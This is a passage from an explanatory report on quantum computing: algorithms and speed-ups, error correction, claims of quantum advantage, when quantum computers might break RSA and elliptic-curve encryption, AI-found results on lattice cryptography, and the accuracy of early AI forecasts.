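The most famous example is factoring, for which Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm in 1994. It works by finding the length of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, dividing the powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, which repeat every four steps. Raising 2 to half that length gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, an ordinary computer could not find the length of the pattern in any reasonable time. A quantum computer can find it by using interference to cancel the wrong lengths.

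Searching without a pattern to exploit is much harder. Suppose one of a trillion possible keys opens a lock. An ordinary computer might have to try them all. In Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm, every key starts with an amplitude of one-millionth. Each step at first adds about two-millionths to the right key's amplitude, which gets close to 1 after roughly 785,000 steps. This speed-up is quadratic, meaning that the number of steps falls to roughly its square root. Mathematicians proved in the 1990s that no quantum algorithm can do better at this kind of search.

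| Problem | Speed-up over the best known ordinary methods |
|---|---|
| Factoring, and simulating many molecules and materials | Exponential (the advantage multiplies as the problem grows) |
| Finding certain hidden patterns in noisy data | Quartic (a trillion steps become a thousand) |
| General search, optimisation and estimating financial risk | Quadratic (a trillion steps become a million) |
| Word processing, web pages and most business software | None known |

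A large quantum speed-up is less certain for simulation than for factoring. *The Grand Challenge of Quantum Applications* (Babbush, King and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, says that physicists widely believe many quantum systems are too hard for ordinary computers to simulate, but have convincingly shown a large speed-up on typical cases for very few of them.

### What the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem rules out

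In the late 2000s Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that, for yes-or-no questions, certain exponential speed-ups always depend on a pattern. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof. Its research system, using an unreleased Anthropic model, had found the proof on the third day of a run.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains that the theorem is about how many times a computer must look at its input, a long string of bits. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, whereas a quantum computer can cover many positions in superposition. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after T looks. By the theorem, for nearly all strings, an ordinary computer can closely estimate the quantum computer's chance of answering yes, using a number of looks that grows no faster than a fixed power of T. If T were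 100 and the power were four, the ordinary computer would need at most about 100 million looks. If the gap were exponential, it could need 2^100 looks, which is more than a million trillion trillion.

The proof depends on how much influence single bits have. The chance of a yes is always a polynomial in the bits, such as this small example from PSI:

Chance of yes = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

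The chance of a yes is between 60% and 90% if x₄ is 1, and between 10% and 40% if it is 0. An ordinary computer can therefore identify the more likely answer by reading only this bit. PSI proved that whenever the chance of a yes varies appreciably between strings, at least one bit has a substantial influence, however long the string is. The ordinary computer can keep reading the most influential bit until the remaining bits hardly affect the chance.

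In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says the theorem rules out only a type of speed-up that most experts already doubted. He was replying to people who read far too much into it, such as a computer scientist who told 137,000 followers on X that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". The theorem does not affect Shor's algorithm, whose input has a pattern, or the simulation of chemistry. Exponential speed-ups are possible even on random inputs if the task is to find a solution rather than to answer yes or no. The theorem does make it harder to imagine quantum computers speeding up everything. To get another exponential speed-up on a yes-or-no question, researchers would first have to find the right pattern in it.

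### From physical to logical qubits

Heat, stray fields and imperfect controls disturb qubits. A good physical qubit fails about once in a thousand operations, while useful algorithms may need billions. Engineers protect ordinary bits by storing copies and taking the majority value. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time. But it is physically impossible to copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring a qubit destroys its superposition.

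Engineers instead spread one logical qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly check whether groups of them are consistent. The checks reveal errors without revealing the stored information, and a program called a decoder works out which errors probably occurred. Extra qubits also bring extra errors, so this helps only if the physical error rate, p, is below some threshold:

Logical error rate ∝ (p ÷ threshold)^((d+1)/2)

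Here d is the code's distance, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit undetected. If p is a tenth of the threshold, going from distance 3 to distance 5 cuts the logical error rate tenfold, and going to distance 7 cuts it tenfold again. If p is above the threshold, adding qubits makes logical errors more frequent.

The company Quantinuum reported the best result so far in October 2026. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers stored a logical qubit on Helios, a machine that uses charged barium atoms.

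| Distance | Physical qubits | Errors per million rounds of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 5 |

Each increase in distance made errors about 12 times rarer, whereas on Google's Willow chip in late 2024 it roughly halved them. If the 12-fold reduction continued, a distance of 21 would need 661 physical qubits and give less than one error in a trillion rounds. Nine times as many qubits would make errors more than 30 million times rarer.

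The lowest error rate comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. Helios has 98 qubits, and a machine with hundreds of thousands might be noisier. Storing information is also easier than calculating with it. Lavasani and colleagues tested operations between two logical qubits at distance 5 and found about 70 errors per million, but they used only operations that an ordinary computer can simulate easily. Quantum computers also need other operations, which take more resources to protect.

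Other designs are improving too. *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) describes another experiment on Helios, which stored two logical qubits in a block of 20 physical qubits, not counting those used for checks. Doubling the block from 10 to 20 qubits made errors 4.5 times rarer. Atom Computing, which uses uncharged atoms, also reduced errors by adding qubits, according to Tech Times' *Atom Computing Runs First Multi-Round Error Correction on Neutral-Atom Quantum Chip* (2026).

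The number of logical qubits a company announces is of little use by itself. Ivezic (2026) explains in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that Infleqtion made 30 logical qubits from 80 atoms, but with a code distance of only 2. Such a code can detect an error but cannot identify the affected qubit, so the operators must discard the run.

### Claims to have beaten ordinary computers

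IBM (2026) announced on 30 July that it had used 70 logical qubits to finish a calculation in 15 minutes that would take ordinary computers infeasibly long. Within weeks, Manabe, Gu and Pan reproduced the results in 37 minutes on 256 graphics chips (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026). They had noticed that IBM's qubits formed an open chain, which made the calculation much easier to divide up.

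IBM and its partners then joined the ends of the chain to make a ring of 64 qubits. Manabe and colleagues think their method cannot simulate this version. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes the new experiment, which still detects errors but does not correct them. The researchers kept only the runs without a detected error, about one in 2,600. They acknowledge that this cannot continue indefinitely, because longer calculations leave ever fewer such runs.

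Earlier claims had a similar history. Babbush and colleagues list results announced by IBM and D-Wave in 2024 and by Quantinuum in 2025 that other groups later challenged or simulated on ordinary computers. A Google result from 2025 still held in December of that year. Hernández (August 2026) reported in *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* that ordinary computers were more accurate than a specialised quantum machine at simulating some disordered magnets. The boundary between what quantum and ordinary computers can do keeps moving because algorithms for ordinary computers improve too.

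IBM's calculation also has no practical use. It produces random strings of bits from a complicated distribution, and Babbush and colleagues argue that such output cannot be useful because nobody can efficiently check it. At the end of 2025 they knew of no quantum computer that had conclusively beaten ordinary computers at a problem of real-world importance.

### How a quadratic speed-up can vanish

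Logical operations on a quantum computer would be slow even if error correction worked perfectly. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, by Babbush, McClean and colleagues at Google (2020), estimates that one basic logical operation would take about 170 millionths of a second on an error-corrected machine made of superconducting circuits. An ordinary processor performs billions of operations a second.

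They considered a simple step that needs only 100 such operations, and a more realistic one from an optimisation method called simulated annealing. The simple step takes 17 thousandths of a second on the quantum computer and 33 billionths of a second on an ordinary processor. The realistic step takes 440 thousandths of a second on the quantum computer and 7 billionths of a second on the ordinary processor. The table applies these times to a problem that needs a million quantum steps or a trillion ordinary ones.

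| | Simple step | Realistic step |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computer, a million steps | 4.7 hours | 5.1 days |
| One ordinary processor, a trillion steps | 9.2 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 1,000 ordinary processors | 33 seconds | 7 seconds |

The quantum computer wins only in the most favourable case, against a single processor. On a big enough problem it would eventually overtake any number of processors, but the problem might have to be enormous. For a speed-up of order k (2 for quadratic, 4 for quartic), the shortest calculation on which the quantum computer breaks even takes:

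Break-even time = q × (q × S ÷ c)^(1/(k−1))

Here q is the time for one quantum step, c is the time for one ordinary step, and S is the number of ordinary processors. With the realistic step and 1,000 processors, the break-even time is 880 years for a quadratic speed-up, 1.3 days for a cubic one and 29 minutes for a quartic one.

Faster error correction would help a great deal, because the break-even time for a quadratic speed-up grows with the square of q. Making the quantum computer 100 times as fast would reduce 880 years to 32 days. But machines like Helios would be at a disadvantage, because Babbush and colleagues expected computers made of charged atoms to be about 100 times slower than superconducting ones, which would make the break-even time 10,000 times as long.

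Later estimates have not overturned this conclusion. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), a study of a financial calculation, gave somewhat less pessimistic figures but also found that a quadratic speed-up was unlikely to give a practical advantage on early machines. In 2025 the Google team still thought that any practical advantage in the next two decades would probably require more than a quadratic speed-up. That would exclude most of the hoped-for business uses and leave mainly code-breaking and the simulation of nature.

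### Chemistry, materials and medicine

The strongest argument that quantum computers could be transformative is their potential to simulate quantum systems. An exact description of 50 interacting electron spins can require about 2^50 amplitudes, which would fill about 18 million gigabytes of memory. Each extra spin doubles that amount. A quantum computer could hold the same description in 50 logical qubits. Google researchers have worked out in detail how such simulations might help with fusion energy, batteries and drugs.

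Chemistry has transformed civilisation before. In 1913 a German factory began making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and fertiliser from this process now helps to feed roughly half of humanity. The process needs high temperatures and pressures, but some bacteria make ammonia in ordinary soil using an enzyme. The enzyme's core, FeMoco, is a favourite target for quantum simulation. If chemists learned to imitate the enzyme, fertiliser might become much cheaper. A superconductor that worked at room temperature, unlike YBCO, could change how people generate and transmit electricity.

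But a simulation only suggests what to make. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *A quantum CEO says AI gets 10,000 drug candidates down to 500* that Quantinuum's chief executive, Raj Hazra, says his machines can narrow those 500 to five. Even if they can, doctors must still test the five on patients, which takes years, and most drugs that enter trials fail. Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop, including two to choose the candidate. Choosing it instantly would still leave ten years of work. Better candidates might also fail less often, which could matter more than the time saved.

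The evidence so far is thin. *Quantum Computing in Bioinformatics, by the Numbers* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that 36 of 53 peer-reviewed studies of quantum computing in bioinformatics never used a quantum computer. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) describes a simulation of more than a million atoms that used a quantum computer for part of the work, but calls it "not quite a quantum triumph yet".

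Ordinary AI may also take over some of the work. Babbush and colleagues note that many important simulations, including those of FeMoco, involve a limited number of separate calculations. A quantum computer might solve some of them, and an ordinary machine-learning model trained on the answers might predict the rest. The discoveries would remain valuable, but demand for quantum computers could fall.

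If simulation did transform the economy, it would probably do so gradually. Artificial fertiliser took decades to spread, but people cannot now give it up without mass starvation. That change was slow but irreversible, like the spread of farming. Coming to depend on a benefit is also not necessarily a point of no return, because it may not reduce the chance of an acceptable future.

### Quantum machine learning

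Faster AI training would have much wider effects than better chemistry. Hopes for it grew after 2008, when three researchers found a quantum algorithm for large systems of linear equations, which are common in machine learning. The speed-up can be exponential, but only if the computer can prepare the data quickly, most of the numbers in the equations are zero, and small errors in the data don't greatly change the solution. Even then, the algorithm produces a quantum state from which the user can draw samples, not the whole solution.

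Preparing the data can take more time than the faster calculation saves. A quantum computer that loaded one number every millionth of a second would need more than 11 days to load a trillion numbers. Babbush and colleagues note that the original paper has more than 4,000 citations, but they know of no promising practical use with more than a quadratic speed-up.

Some of the apparent advantage came from an unfair comparison. In 2016 two researchers published a quantum algorithm for recommending products, such as films, that seemed exponentially faster than any ordinary one. In 2018 Ewin Tang, then a student of Aaronson's, tried to prove that no ordinary algorithm could match it, but instead found one that came close enough to remove the exponential gap. The quantum algorithm relied on storing the data so that the computer could quickly pick entries at random, favouring large ones, and Tang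 gave an ordinary computer the same kind of access. Other researchers soon used similar methods to remove the exponential advantage from several more quantum machine-learning algorithms.

Some exponential quantum speed-ups in learning still hold, but mostly for artificial problems or for data from quantum experiments. Language models learn from trillions of words of ordinary text. This is close to the worst case for quantum computers, which load data slowly, so they are unlikely to speed up the training of such models much in the near future. They might still supply accurate data for AI models that specialise in chemistry.

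### Is there a feedback loop?

AI might accelerate its own development because better AI can supply more research labour, which a better quantum computer does not. A quantum computer might simulate materials for better qubits, but engineers' main difficulties are manufacturing large numbers of qubits and controlling them precisely. Even with a perfect simulation, they would still have to build and test each new machine. No evidence so far suggests that quantum computers could speed up their own development enough to cause explosive progress.

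AI has more to offer quantum computing than the other way round. Lavasani and colleagues trained two neural networks as decoders, which identify errors in a quantum computer so that they can be corrected. At code distance 7, one network failed three times in 29,000 runs and the other five times. The best conventional decoder also failed three times, but it is generally too slow to correct errors during a calculation. At distance 5, the networks failed roughly twice as often as the conventional decoder. If AI research accelerates sharply, quantum computing may therefore advance faster too, but as a consequence of the AI explosion rather than a separate cause of upheaval. AI could also discover better algorithms for ordinary computers, which would leave fewer problems for which quantum computers are useful.

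Quantum computers could still become useful quite suddenly without any feedback, as aircraft broke the record for crossing the Atlantic once they could fly far enough. Lavasani and colleagues say Helios's error rates are close to what a calculation of about a million operations requires, while useful algorithms may need billions. At Helios's rate of error suppression, three more increases in code distance would make logical errors about 1,700 times rarer, using roughly three and a half times as many physical qubits per logical qubit. Quantum computers might therefore go from solving no useful problems to solving several within a few generations of hardware. People would have some warning if they followed error rates and qubit numbers, but very little if they waited for the first useful result.

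## When will quantum computers break today's encryption, and could the damage be undone?

Quantum computers could do the most harm by breaking encryption. Most secure communication relies on two kinds of mathematical problem that a quantum computer could solve efficiently with Shor's algorithm. Q-day is the day a quantum computer can run that algorithm on the keys now in wide use. In the latest annual survey by the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, experts' estimates of the chance of Q-day within ten years averaged between 28% and 49%. Some of the harm begins earlier, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them after Q-day.

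### Why Shor's algorithm breaks RSA and elliptic curves

Public-key encryption lets people who have never met exchange secrets. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which decrypts it. In RSA, one such system, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers.

A toy version of RSA uses the primes 7 and 11. The public key is their product, 77, and another number, such as 13. To send the number 2, the sender calculates 2^13, which is 8,192, and divides by 77, leaving a remainder of 30. The recipient uses the private key, 37, to calculate 30^37, then divides by 77 and gets a remainder of 2, the original number. Anyone who knows the primes can work out the private key, because 13 × 37 is one more than a multiple of (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. Factoring 77 is easy, but the 2,048-bit numbers in RSA-2048, a common version,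 have 617 digits. No published method would let ordinary computers factor one in a reasonable time.

Shor's algorithm finds a number's prime factors from a repeating pattern, as it did for 15. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of 77. When powers of 18 are divided by 77, the remainders repeat every 30 steps, and 18^15 leaves 43. Of the numbers on either side of 43, 42 shares the factor 7 with 77, and 44 shares the factor 11.

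Elliptic-curve encryption uses a rule for "adding" points on a curve. The owner of a key adds together k copies of a public starting point, G, to get another point, Q, then publishes Q and keeps k secret. Calculating Q from k is quick, but finding k from Q is extremely slow for ordinary computers. A quantum computer can look for a pattern in the combinations aG + bQ. Since Q equals kG, the result stays the same whenever b rises by one and a falls by k, so the pattern reveals k.

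### What depends on these keys

Browsers and messaging services use public-key encryption to protect data sent over the internet. Computers also use it for digital signatures, which let a phone check that a software update came from its manufacturer. Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve signatures to establish who may spend a coin.

Much stored data instead uses symmetric encryption, in which the same key locks and unlocks the data. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* lists symmetric encryption as unaffected. The best known quantum attack on a good symmetric cipher is a general search, which gives only a quadratic speed-up, so finding a 256-bit key would still take about 2^128 steps.

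However, two computers that have never communicated before usually need public-key encryption to agree on a symmetric key. An eavesdropper who recorded the whole conversation could use a quantum computer to break the public-key encryption, recover the symmetric key and read the rest.

### How big a machine would it take?

In 2012 researchers thought that breaking RSA-2048 would take a billion physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) reduced the estimate to 20 million. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced it again, to under a million qubits running for less than a week. Gidney made the same assumptions about hardware as in 2019, including one error per thousand operations, so this second reduction came entirely from better algorithms and error correction.

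One improvement, doing the arithmetic approximately, reduced the number of logical qubits from more than 6,000 to about 1,400. Three other researchers had published the idea in 2024, but their version needed about a thousand times as many operations as earlier methods. Gidney's needed roughly twice as many as those methods.

Another improvement was to store idle logical qubits more densely. At any moment 1,280 of the logical qubits are idle, and Gidney stores each in 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352. This reduces the total number of physical qubits the machine needs from about 2.1 million to about 900,000.

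Gidney saw no way to cut the number by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. Most of the lower estimates published in 2026 do change them. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, consider a machine whose qubits are atoms that lasers can move during a calculation. Because any atom can interact with any other, the machine can use error-correcting codes that need only three or four physical qubits to store each logical one. But each round of error checks takes a thousandth of a second, a thousand times longer than Gidney assumed. Breaking RSA-2048 would take 97 days with 102,000 atoms, and far longer with a smaller machine. Researchers have trapped 6,100 atoms at once, but have performed error-corrected calculations on only about 500.

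Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that 22,593 "cat qubits" could break RSA-2048 in about three days. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits that strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error, and most of the team work for Alice & Bob, a French company that builds them. The calculation assumes that a qubit would go about 100 years without an error of the suppressed kind, far longer than anyone has measured. If it went only an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

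Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, returned to Gidney's hardware model in November. They halved the number of resource-intensive operations but still needed nearly a million physical qubits. By their count, the running time fell only from 3.1 days to 2.7. This supports Gidney's view that large reductions on that kind of hardware are becoming harder to find. They also borrowed techniques from a group that had used language models to search for better circuits, so AI is already helping to reduce the resources needed.

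| Date of estimate | Type of qubit | Physical qubits for RSA-2048 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | The same | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| March 2026 | Movable atoms | 102,000 | 97 days |
| October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.1 days |
| November 2026 | As in 2019 | Under 1 million | 2.7 days |

The estimates do not fall steadily, because designs rest on different assumptions. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (May 2026) describes a design that spreads the calculation over several linked machines and needs far more atoms than Cain and colleagues' does.

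Q-day can therefore come closer without any progress in hardware. As an invented example, if the best machine had 1,000 sufficiently good qubits and that number doubled every year, it would reach 20 million in about 14 years, a million in ten and 23,000 in four and a half. At that rate, the twentyfold reduction between 2019 and 2025 in the number of qubits needed would bring Q-day forward by more than four years.

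Quantum computers will probably break elliptic-curve cryptography before RSA, because elliptic-curve keys are much shorter for the same security against ordinary computers. Cain and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer using 26,000 atoms as qubits could break a common 256-bit curve in about ten days. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that one with 30,000 cat qubits could do it in one hour.

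### Forecasts of Q-day

The Global Risk Institute's survey is the longest-running series of expert forecasts. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts from Canada and elsewhere, who thought the timeline had accelerated. The report is dated 9 March 2026, according to a review also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), so it predates that year's new estimates for atoms and cat qubits.

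Participants choose a range of probabilities for each period, so the result is also a range. It runs from the average of the low ends to the average of the high ends.

| Survey | Q-day within 5 years | Q-day within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Up to 11% | Up to 31% |
| 2024 | Up to 14% | 19–34% |
| 2025 | – | 28–49% |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The latest figure comes from *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*, which also reports that half the experts put the ten-year chance at roughly 50% or more. The rise is larger than one would expect from moving the ten-year window forward by a year. But with only 26 respondents, a few new participants or changed opinions can move the average by several points.

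In 2020 Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel instead extrapolated a trend that combined the number of qubits in each machine with its error rate. They estimated a less than 5% chance that a quantum computer could break RSA-2048 before 2039. They projected only hardware progress, so more efficient algorithms could bring the date forward even if hardware kept to its trend. The experts of 2025 gave a probability several times higher for an earlier date.

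In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, cited a Metaculus median of 2040 for quantum computers breaking modern encryption, with about a 20% chance before the end of 2030. The experts surveyed in 2024 gave at most a 14% chance of this happening within five years. The Metaculus forecast predates the estimates of 2026.

Project Eleven (2026), a company that works to protect cryptocurrencies from quantum computers, puts Q-day at 2033 in its main scenario, 2030 if progress is fast and 2042 if it is slow. The company has a commercial interest in early dates. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) combines hardware trends, the falling requirements for breaking encryption and expert surveys into one distribution, which has two peaks. The median of such a distribution can fall between the peaks, in a year when Q-day is unlikely.

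### Official deadlines

Governments have set deadlines for switching to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian encryption standards, published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). It deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026) and disallows them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

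An executive order of June 2026 requires American agencies to switch their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031. Britain and the European Union aim to finish most of their migration by 2035. The deadline for new equipment for American national security systems is 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

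Gidney supported the 2030 and 2035 deadlines, which are not forecasts, because he did not want security to depend on slow progress in quantum computing. He did not expect a quantum computer large enough to break today's encryption by 2030.

### Mosca's inequality

Whether a deadline is early enough depends on how long the data must stay secret. Michele Mosca, who also runs the expert survey, expressed this as a simple inequality. Some data is at risk if:

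X + Y > Z

X is how many years the data must stay secret, Y is how many years migration takes, and Z is how many years remain until Q-day.

Suppose data must stay secret for 15 years (X), migration takes eight (Y), and Q-day is 12 years away. X and Y add up to 23 years, so Q-day comes 11 years too soon. The last message sent with the old encryption, eight years from now, would need to stay secret until year 23, but a spy could read it in year 12. A message sent today would become readable three years too early. Messages from the past three years are also at risk, and even immediate migration couldn't protect them.

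The excess, X + Y − Z, is also the number of years of traffic at risk. Here it is 11, the past three years plus the eight years of migration. To protect everything, the organisation would have had to finish migrating three years ago, and therefore start in 2015. That was never realistic, because NIST published its first standard for post-quantum encryption only in 2024.

| Data must stay secret for | Q-day in 12 years, 8-year migration | Q-day in 12 years, 4-year migration | Q-day in 7 years, 8-year migration |
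|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | None | None | 3 years of traffic |
| 5 years | 1 year of traffic | None | 6 years |
| 10 years | 6 years | 2 years | 11 years |
| 15 years | 11 years | 7 years | 16 years |

Organisations have different deadlines for replacing today's encryption. A shop's card payments may need to stay secret for only a couple of years, while diplomatic messages and medical records may need decades of secrecy. The Global Risk Institute's *2023 Quantum Threat Timeline Report* therefore advises each organisation to work out its deadline from how long its data must stay secret, how long migration will take and how much risk it will accept.

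For a single message, though, the point of no return is exact, because the sender cannot make a copy secret again once a spy has recorded it. Suppose a message must stay secret for ten years and the sender wants at least a 90% chance of that. By the experts' estimates, the chance that nobody can decrypt a recorded copy within those ten years is only 51% to 72%. The sender therefore passed the point of no return by sending the message, even if Q-day turns out to be decades away.

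Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that, according to the National Security Agency (NSA), adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. The NSA handles American codebreaking and protects secret government networks.

### A disaster for civilisation or a limited loss?

Q-day would do the most damage if it came early and in secret. Germany used its Enigma cipher machines throughout the Second World War without realising that the Allies were reading many of the messages. A government with the first large quantum computer would have the same reason as the Allies to keep its codebreaking secret. Rivals might keep trusting broken encryption for years, while the government learned their military plans and the identities of their spies.

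Forged signatures could be worse than stolen secrets. An attacker who could forge a manufacturer's signature might send harmful software to power stations, hospitals or banks, and their machines would accept it as genuine. Some devices have the manufacturer's public key built into their hardware, so engineers would have to replace them. An attack on many of these systems at once could cause harm that lasted after the encryption was repaired.

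Several facts suggest a more limited loss. Replacements for RSA and elliptic curves already exist, and Google's Chrome browser uses one to agree on keys. Forgery, unlike decryption, is mostly a future threat. If a power company switches to post-quantum signatures before Q-day, its equipment will no longer accept harmful updates that carry forged RSA or elliptic-curve signatures. Organisations that migrate in time therefore keep control of their systems, although their old secrets are still exposed.

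The first machines would also be slow. At Gidney's rate of five days per key, one machine could break about 70 RSA keys a year. At the faster rate Pappalardo and colleagues estimate for elliptic curves, it could break about 8,500 keys a year. Web browsers normally set up new temporary keys for each connection, so a spy with years of recorded traffic would have to choose targets carefully. Long-lived signature keys would be much more attractive targets, because one key can authenticate many messages or updates.

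The Venona project was a small test of delayed decryption. In the 1940s American codebreakers recorded Soviet messages, and years later they began to read some of them because Soviet clerks had reused single-use keys. The decrypted messages helped expose Klaus Fuchs, who had passed atomic bomb secrets to Moscow. The Soviet Union could not make those messages secret again, but it lasted another four decades. Venona broke only a small fraction of one country's messages, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if many countries lost secrets at once.

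The theft of cryptocurrency can be a permanent but limited loss. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, but nobody can reverse a Bitcoin transaction without the agreement of much of its network. Owners can move their coins to safer addresses once the network supports post-quantum signatures. If they have died or lost their keys, nobody can move the coins for them. *Quantum Horizon* separates coins that owners can still move from those they can't, because migration can protect only the first group. If thieves took the second group, they might destroy confidence in the currency, but people could still trade in other ways.

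Q-day looks like a point of no return for many individual secrets, but not for civilisation. People who have lost their secrets can usually still vote, negotiate, repair systems and change course. The main exceptions would be a Q-day so early that signatures in vital infrastructure were still vulnerable, or one that gave a single government a lasting military advantage. Migration to post-quantum cryptography is a good remedy for the first danger but only partly helps with the second, because it cannot protect encrypted plans that a rival has already recorded.

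### What AI found in late 2026

Migration works only if the new encryption is safe, and AI has made that easier to test. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results that one of its internal models had found about lattices, which are regular grids of points that can have hundreds of dimensions. NIST's main post-quantum standards rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. Their lattices have a repeating structure, which makes the encryption faster but gives an attacker more patterns to exploit.

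The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, saw the results two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the main one is a quantum algorithm for some structured lattices. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows much more slowly than an exponential as the problem gets bigger. A simplified comparison shows the difference:

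| Size of problem, n | Exponential, 2^n steps | Quasi-polynomial, n^(log₂ n) steps |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^64 |
| 512 | 2^512 | 2^81 |

The real attack needs far more computation than this table suggests. According to CIRG, even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the smallest versions of NIST's standards, whereas Gidney's method for RSA-2048 needs only about 2^33 of its most demanding operations. Older attacks on the present standards need less computation than the new one, but they are also far beyond practical reach.

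CIRG expects the attack to improve but recommends that organisations keep migrating, because waiting would leave them with encryption that is much easier for a quantum computer to break. It also advises them to choose the strongest settings they can, combine methods based on different kinds of mathematics, and build systems that let them replace one method with another quickly. Some of Anthropic's other results are reassuring because they strengthen the case for lattices without the repeating structure. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's research and remained confident in its standards.

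A separate set of discoveries caused more alarm. On 2 December three American agencies, ONCD, NSA and CISA, announced that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for faster upgrades. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies backed the call the same day. A cryptographer told her that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

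Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on 5 December that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. According to the companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies said they would not publish their methods.

Neither the agencies nor the companies have named the affected encryption, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the problem is. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the companies confirmed that weaknesses exist, but a weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical.

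The episode weakens any forecast that treats hardware progress as the only threat to current encryption. Governments can watch companies build larger quantum computers over several years, which gives them some warning of Q-day. But whoever makes a mathematical discovery can keep it secret, so the public may get no warning. AI that finds mathematical weaknesses in today's encryption could therefore make the loss of that encryption more sudden, and an attack that ran on ordinary computers could come before Q-day.

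AI companies have also shown that some organisations can migrate much faster than governments have assumed. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish several years from now but now aim for the first half of 2027. In the earlier example, cutting the migration from eight years to six months would reduce the traffic at risk from 11 years' worth to three and a half.

A power company with thousands of old devices cannot replace its encryption as quickly as a software company. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) warns that a rushed migration would cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. NIST has nevertheless said it will soon bring its deadlines forward, so the 2030 and 2035 dates in its October report may change.

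## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress by wide margins. In the 1950s and 1960s, some of the field's founders expected machines to match people within about twenty years, and they were wrong by decades. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. But forecasters have more often overestimated how quickly AI would change jobs and transport.

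### The first AI researchers

In the best-known failed AI forecast, Herbert Simon, who helped to found the field, predicted that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this to 1965, when Simon published *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960.

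Simon added that people would keep an advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face, so he did not expect machines to take every job. He was still far too optimistic about the technology. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997.

In 1962, I. J. Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, which put his date sixteen years later than before.

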